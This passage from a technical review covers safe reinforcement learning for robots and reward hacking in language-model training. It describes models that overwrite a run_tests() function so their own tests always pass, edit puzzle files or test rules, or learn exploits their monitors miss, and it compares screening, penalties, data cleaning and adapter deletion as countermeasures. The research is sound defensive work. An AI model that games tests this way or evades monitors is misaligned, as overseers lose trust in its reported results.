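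Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that errors of this policy need not accumulate. Let h be a robot's distance from the edge of a safety margin, so that h is negative inside the margin. The filter allows h to shrink at a rate of at most αh, which means that a robot must slow down as it gets closer and must back away once it is inside. If the unfiltered policy exceeds this rate by ν_t at step t, then for time steps of length Δt

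$$h_{t+1}\ge(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h_t-\Delta t\,\nu_t.$$

With α = 3 per second and steps of 0.05 seconds, each step multiplies the effect of earlier errors by 0.85. A robot that starts outside the margin and never exceeds the permitted rate by more than ν̄ therefore satisfies h ≥ −ν̄/α, however long the episode lasts. The margin around obstacles is 0.075 m wide, so the robot cannot hit one if it always exceeds the permitted rate by less than 0.225 m/s.

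This avoids the H² growth because the policy has learned to recover, but it requires a small excess in every state that the robot visits. Training only makes the excess small on average over the sampled arrangements. To derive a collision probability from that average, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the sampled arrangements cover the states met at deployment. Even if the two distributions match, the bound is loose. With a typical (root-mean-square) excess of 0.05 m/s, it allows a collision probability of about 5% per obstacle at every step, which gives no useful limit over an episode of 1,000 steps. The proof also applies only to robots that can set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, an extra error term can use up most of the margin.

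The experimental evidence is much stronger. Without a filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots. The next table shows what each component contributed for robots that control their acceleration. SAC, the alternative to IQL, learned from the proposed actions. All the policies were trained with three robots, and the last column shows their results in a larger team.

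| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

SAC trained without collisions, so its result shows that safe training does not guarantee safe deployment. With three robots, learning from executed actions prevented most collisions, but preventing the rest required synthetic states. Without those states, every policy failed in crowded settings. Distillation alone was the safest method for the larger team. Reinforcement learning mainly helped robots reach their goals. With 16 robots, 99.6% did so under the full method, compared with 92.6% under distillation alone. Doubling the weight on distillation in the full method lowered the collision rate for 16 robots from 7.0% to 1.3%.

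### Avoiding what the model does not know

Another option is to keep the filter and have it reject unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., April 2026) presents such a method, called Dyna-SAuR. It trains an ensemble of seven models to predict the next state and excludes any state-action pair for which their combined prediction is too uncertain.

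Training repeats three stages. First, the models learn from all the real data collected so far. The filter then learns in simulated episodes, where it receives a reward of 1 for each step in the region that is safe and where the models' uncertainty is low, and a large penalty for leaving that region. Finally, the policy acts in the real environment with the filter on. The new data reduce the models' uncertainty about more states, so the next filter can be less restrictive. The simulated training emphasizes failures and high-reward episodes, and many episodes start shortly before an earlier simulated failure. Without this emphasis, failures in the real environment increased.

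Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR over ten runs on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart had to reach a goal without dropping its pole, and in Walker, a two-legged robot had to walk fast without falling.

| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps of earlier data | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Failures after that | At most one | At least 100 times fewer than other methods |
| Performance | Best of the safe methods | Similar to PPO-Lagrangian |

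The failure counts leave out the earlier data. For Walker, this data came from a partly trained walking agent, with every second action replaced by a random one. The other safe methods also had a training period of the same length in which failures were not counted, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that a robot could learn to walk from scratch with so few falls. Filtering also lowered reward, as an otherwise similar method without a filter earned more in both tasks. In Walker, the region of certainty grew less, and performance stagnated.

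Dyna-SAuR addresses the danger of unfamiliar states, but Eisele and colleagues did not test it with changed dynamics or without the filter. Its uncertainty estimate may not detect changed dynamics. If all seven models have learned from a dry road, they will all predict that a car 45 m from the wall can stop, and they will all be wrong on a wet road. Their predictions differ only in states that were rare in the data, and the models can be corrected only after new records arrive.

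### Which guarantees survive

The next table shows how each shift affects the main guarantees. "Compliant data" refers to the proof by induction for a policy that takes only retained actions.

| Guarantee | Policy makes small errors | Dynamics change | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant data | Lost, since one action outside the data can break it | Lost, since the same action can lead elsewhere | Kept, if the data contain the executed actions |
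| Sound safety filter | Kept, since it checks every proposal | Kept only if its model covers the new dynamics | Lost |
| Cost measured within budget | Kept, since the measured cost includes the errors | Lost | Lost, if the filter was on during measurement |
| Distillation bound | Kept while the excess stays small | Lost without a new proof | Kept, under the same condition |

Only a sound filter that always assumes a wet road handles both small errors and a change in road conditions. The table omits the learned filters from Ju and colleagues and from Dyna-SAuR because neither is guaranteed to block every unsafe action.

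Gadipudi and colleagues' trial on real drones comes closest to testing several shifts at once. Teams of three or five small quadrotors flew policies trained in simulation, without a filter, and avoided contact in 17 of 18 flights. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow gap and the policy steered them into each other. The change in dynamics was mild, because a separate controller kept each drone within 2.4 cm of its commanded position 95% of the time.

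## Discarding flagged outputs when training language models

Language models also learn by reinforcement. The model answers a prompt, a program or another model scores the answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is a trajectory, usually called a rollout in this field. Scoring programs have flaws that a model can learn to exploit, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

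One response to exploits is to flag them with a monitor, which can be a classifier or a second language model, and drop the flagged rollouts from the policy update. This is called screening. It resembles filtered imitation, except that the update still weights the remaining rollouts by their reward.

### What dropping a rollout does to the update

The basic policy-gradient update compares each rollout's reward r with a baseline b, usually an average reward. GRPO uses the average over several answers to the same prompt and divides the difference by their standard deviation. Leaving out that division, screening changes the update to

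$$g=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[m(\tau)\,(r(\tau)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

where m is 0 for a flagged rollout τ and 1 for any other. A flagged rollout contributes nothing, exactly as if its reward had equalled the baseline. The update therefore treats it as average and neither encourages nor punishes it. An honest answer that fails, by contrast, scores below average and becomes less likely.

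Suppose a monitor flags every violation by the two-route robot. With no baseline, screening makes no difference, because a violation earns 0 anyway. The shortcut still scores 9 on average and the detour 5, so the robot learns to take the shortcut.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes screening counterproductive. If the robot takes each route half the time, its unflagged runs have an average reward of 7.37. The shortcut then scores 0.9 × (10 − 7.37) = 2.37 and the detour scores −2.37, a gap of 4.74. Without screening, the gap would be only 4, because violations, with rewards far below average, would lower the shortcut's score.

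Penalizing each violation instead of dropping it would make the robot take the detour once the penalty exceeded 40, as in a Lagrangian method.

Unlike the robot's violations, exploits in language models earn a high reward. Discarding them reduces a strong incentive to exploit, but some of it can remain.

### Exploitation despite perfect labels

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested screening on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The model had to solve medium and hard programming problems, and its average success rate before training was 20%. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

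According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would check the answer. If the answer defined its own function with that name, it replaced the real one, so the model could write tests that always passed. Each training run had 400 updates, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per update. The researchers ran every setting with ten random seeds.

Without a monitor, all ten runs learned the exploit. The researchers then screened with ground-truth labels, which removed every true exploit from the policy update. Exploitation still emerged in four of the ten runs.

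The labels were correct under a narrow definition, which counted an answer as an exploit only if it passed its own tests and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the data, as did related answers that failed even their own tests. In a failed run that Wong and colleagues plot, these two kinds made up most of the unscreened answers. Those that solved the problem earned full reward, so the updates reinforced replacing the tests as well as solving the problem.

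A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests, its own tests always pass, and it still replaces them rarely. The average reward is then about 1.1. A full reward of 3.5 is 2.4 above average, and a reward of 0.5 is 0.6 below. Ordinary answers therefore score 0 on average, while answers that replace the tests score as follows:

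| Treatment | Average score for replacing the tests |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.4 |
| Drop true exploits | 0.48 |
| Subtract 3 from true exploits | 0 |
| Subtract 4 from true exploits | −0.8 |
| Drop every answer that replaces the tests | 0 |

Screening removes four fifths of the incentive to replace the tests. The rest remains because only the model's successes count when it replaces the tests, while both successes and failures count when it answers normally. Filtering by outcome biased the robot toward the shortcut in the same way. Dropping every answer that replaces the tests would remove the bias.

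Once the model habitually replaces the tests, any answer that fails to solve the problem becomes an exploit. If the model replaced the tests in every answer and solved 35% of the problems, the other 65% of its answers would be exploits, even though no update had ever reinforced one. In later experiments, Wong and colleagues combined screening with a monitor that flags more answers, to catch many of the attempts as well.

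### Penalties compared with screening

Perfect screening had looked better in the project's first experiments, which the researchers posted on a forum in 2025. With three seeds and 200 updates, the final exploitation rate was 79% without an intervention, 0.9% with screening and about zero with a penalty. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. However, attempts to replace the tests persisted and grew under screening.

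The two sets of results are compatible. If each run has a 40% chance of failing, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time. The later runs were also twice as long, which gave the behavior more time to spread.

The early experiments also tested imperfect monitors. Exploitation rose above 20% in four runs with screening but in only one with a penalty. However, screening did less damage to ordinary learning. At the same monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized ones. A plausible reason is that a false alarm under screening only removes a useful example, while under a penalty it punishes good code.

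A penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the exploits that the monitor misses. In the later experiments, the standard penalty was 3. If a monitor is right 90% of the time, an exploit then earns

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.2 + 3p, including the cost of false alarms. At the 35% success rate that was typical when exploitation emerged, this is 1.25, so honesty pays better. But the two are equal at a success rate of 20%, and on harder problems the exploit pays more. A penalty above 3.75 would make the exploit worse even on problems that the model can never solve.

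Problem difficulty also affected how often models learned the exploit. Without a monitor, they learned it in every run on the hard problem set but in only 60% of runs on an easier set.

Larger penalties can harm task performance. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to evade it, even if the monitor was accurate before training.

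Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening with one type of monitor, a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Their evidence from other tasks is mixed. In a medical task, where the exploit was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, screening with a more sensitive probe and easier questions lowered the exploitation rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In a biography task, where the exploit was to invent facts, the same changes lowered the rate by only 9 points, and screening worked slightly worse than a penalty.

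Penalties can help even when no test defines the right answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write new penalties during training whenever the reward model seemed to favor undesirable behavior. In clinical counseling and creative writing, this improved the final results and allowed longer training before quality declined.

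### Cleaning the data before reinforcement learning

Filtering worked much better in an experiment that applied it earlier. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One file contained a list of numbers and a target to reach by combining them, and the other contained the test. A model could pass the test by solving the puzzle or by changing the numbers, the target or the test itself. The training reward depended only on whether the test passed, but the researchers could check exactly whether the model had solved the puzzle.

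Many developers first train a model to imitate a stronger one and then use reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This ordinary data filter mislabeled about 1.2% of the retained solutions, or roughly 190, in which o4-mini had exploited the test without being asked to.

These few examples had a large effect. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. After imitating the contaminated data, that model began reinforcement learning with almost no exploits but ended with an exploitation rate above 96%.

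The researchers then removed the exploits from the imitation data and repeated the same training, without a filter during reinforcement learning. The exploitation rate stayed near zero throughout, and the model's true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any method they tested. Reward penalties kept exploitation below 20%, and true performance kept improving. A strict instruction not to modify the tests also suppressed exploitation, but the true success rate fell to zero.

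Cleaning the data requires a reliable check of every solution, but only once, whereas a penalty requires a detector throughout training. In this task, the detector can simply compare the files before and after. Khalifa and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the data where possible and using penalties otherwise.

They tested cleaning on only one model, which had not learned the exploit by itself. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did learn it during reinforcement learning alone, so clean imitation data might not have protected that model. In three smaller models trained on 2,000 examples each, exploitation emerged more slowly when 5% of the examples were exploits than when 10% or 20% were.

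*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) provides further evidence that filtering outputs before imitation helps, even when the labels are imperfect. The method samples answers from a model, keeps those with a correct final result, and removes any that a detector flags as exploits. Training on the remaining answers reduced exploitation and improved true performance. Of the answers the detector kept, 88% passed tests designed to expose exploits, compared with 71% for an earlier detector.

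### When compliant answers teach exploitation

Training on compliant data can also make a model exploit tests more often. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by adding a special case for it, which counted as an exploit.

The procedure had three steps:

1. The model wrote solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests, even if this required special cases. It exploited the tests in 28% of its answers.
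2. The researchers generated ten answers per problem, selected compliant ones, removed any remaining exploits and checked the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to imitate these examples, but without the prompt that had encouraged exploits.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited the tests significantly more often than before. When the researchers used the same prompt for generation and training, exploitation fell, so changing the prompt had reversed the filter's effect.

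The likely explanation is that the filter judged only the final code, while the model also imitated the reasoning before it. In the retained examples, the model's reasoning mentioned the test cases half of the time, stated an intention to pass the tests 32% of the time, and pointed out that a test was wrong 20% of the time. This reasoning was a response to an instruction in the original prompt, but the model was trained without that prompt and so learned to reason this way unasked.

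Another possible explanation is that the answers carried hidden statistical traces of the prompt. A model can pick up such traces only if it shares its starting weights with the model that wrote the answers, so the researchers tested this explanation by training other OpenAI models on the same data. Exploitation rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had exploited the tests often from the start, but by less than when the prompt stayed the same. Hidden traces therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though they may have contributed to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

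Labelling errors could also explain the effect, since a language model did most of the checking, but the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task that needed no judge. Selection could matter too, because if the filter removes more examples from problems where exploiting is natural, the remaining data may overrepresent problems where the model considers an exploit that is of little use. Taking the best of ten answers reduces this bias but may not eliminate it.

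The researchers did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation most directly. They also doubt that changed prompts are why leading models exploit rewards today.

### Confining exploits to removable parameters

Developers can limit what flagged rollouts change in the model instead of discarding them. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) restricts every update to directions in which the parameters moved during a few steps of training on clean examples. This restriction substantially delayed exploitation.

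Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, send the flagged rollouts to parameters that they later delete. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Training then follows these rules:

- The model generates its answers with both adapters switched on.
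- An unflagged rollout updates both adapters.
- A flagged rollout updates only the "forget" adapter, with double weight to make up for the parameters it skips.
- After training, the developers delete the forget adapter and keep the "retain" adapter.

In the main version, the retain adapter also trains alone on a separate task without exploits, so that it works after the other adapter is removed.

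As under screening, a flagged rollout has no direct effect on the retain adapter. Unlike under screening, the complete model can keep using the exploits that the monitor detects. Because these still earn full reward, there is less training pressure to discover others that the monitor would miss.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B and a monitor that detected only one exploit, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. A penalty eliminated that exploit, but the model learned to remove the rule against reusing numbers, and did so in about 26% of rollouts. With GRAFT, the exploitation rate after deletion was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on a version without loopholes rose by about 16 percentage points.

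They compared GRAFT with discarding flagged rollouts in six simpler tasks, using a much smaller model. In one task, the model answered questions such as the color of a banana and earned extra reward for adding "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but missed "indeed". Across the six tasks, discarding flagged rollouts and penalizing them both produced models that used almost only undetectable exploits. GRAFT greatly reduced both detectable and undetectable exploits.

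Another experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on coding-agent records, half of which contained exploits, and labelled only a fifth of the exploits. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt asking for exploits.

| Training method | Exploitation when asked to exploit |
|---|---|
| No training | About 30% |
| Imitation after removing every exploit | About 30% |
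| Two adapters, no routing, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

After perfect filtering, which removed every exploit, the model exploited on request as often as it had before training. GRAFT eliminated this behavior with far fewer labels. Without the request, both methods kept exploitation rates below about 5%, so GRAFT had no clear advantage there. Each method had only one training run. Developers also do not always want a model that ignores an explicit request.

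Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty. If the complete model produces only exploits, the retain adapter has no good answers to learn from. GRAFT can also fail when the detected exploits differ too much from the undetected ones. In an addition task, swapping which words the monitor could detect raised the final exploitation rate to about 60%.

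The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based monitors, and the researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail. The results therefore show that GRAFT can succeed where penalties fail, but they do not show how often such cases arise in practice.

### Why the results differ

The experiments applied their filters at different stages and left different behavior in the data:

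| Experiment | Stage of filtering | Related behavior left in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, perfect labels | During reinforcement learning | Replacing the tests without a true exploit | Exploitation in 4 of 10 runs |
| Khalifa and colleagues, cleaned data | Before reinforcement learning | Probably little, since the teacher rarely exploited | Exploitation near zero |
| GPT-4o-mini, changed prompt | Before imitation | Reasoning about how to pass the tests | More exploitation than before |
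| Ward and colleagues, simple tasks | During reinforcement learning | Exploits that the monitor missed | Mostly undetectable exploits |

One difference is that Qwen3-4B could discover the exploit by itself. It replaced the tests in only 0.09% of its answers before training, yet it found the exploit in every unmonitored run. A filter applied during training has to counteract a reward that keeps reinforcing the exploit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the exploit only after seeing examples, so filtering out those examples removed the cause.

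The filters also used different criteria. The labels in Wong and colleagues' experiment did not flag replaced tests if the code was correct, and the check on GPT-4o-mini's answers did not cover the reasoning. In both cases, the retained answers contained a habit that leads to exploits. The solutions in Countdown-Code, by contrast, came from a model that nobody had encouraged to exploit, and no change to the prompt gave their reasoning a new meaning.

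None of these experiments varied the stage, the definition of an exploit and the prompt separately. Researchers could easily test the effect of the definition on Wong and colleagues' task by dropping every answer that replaces the tests, including the correct ones, and checking whether exploitation still emerges in four runs out of ten.
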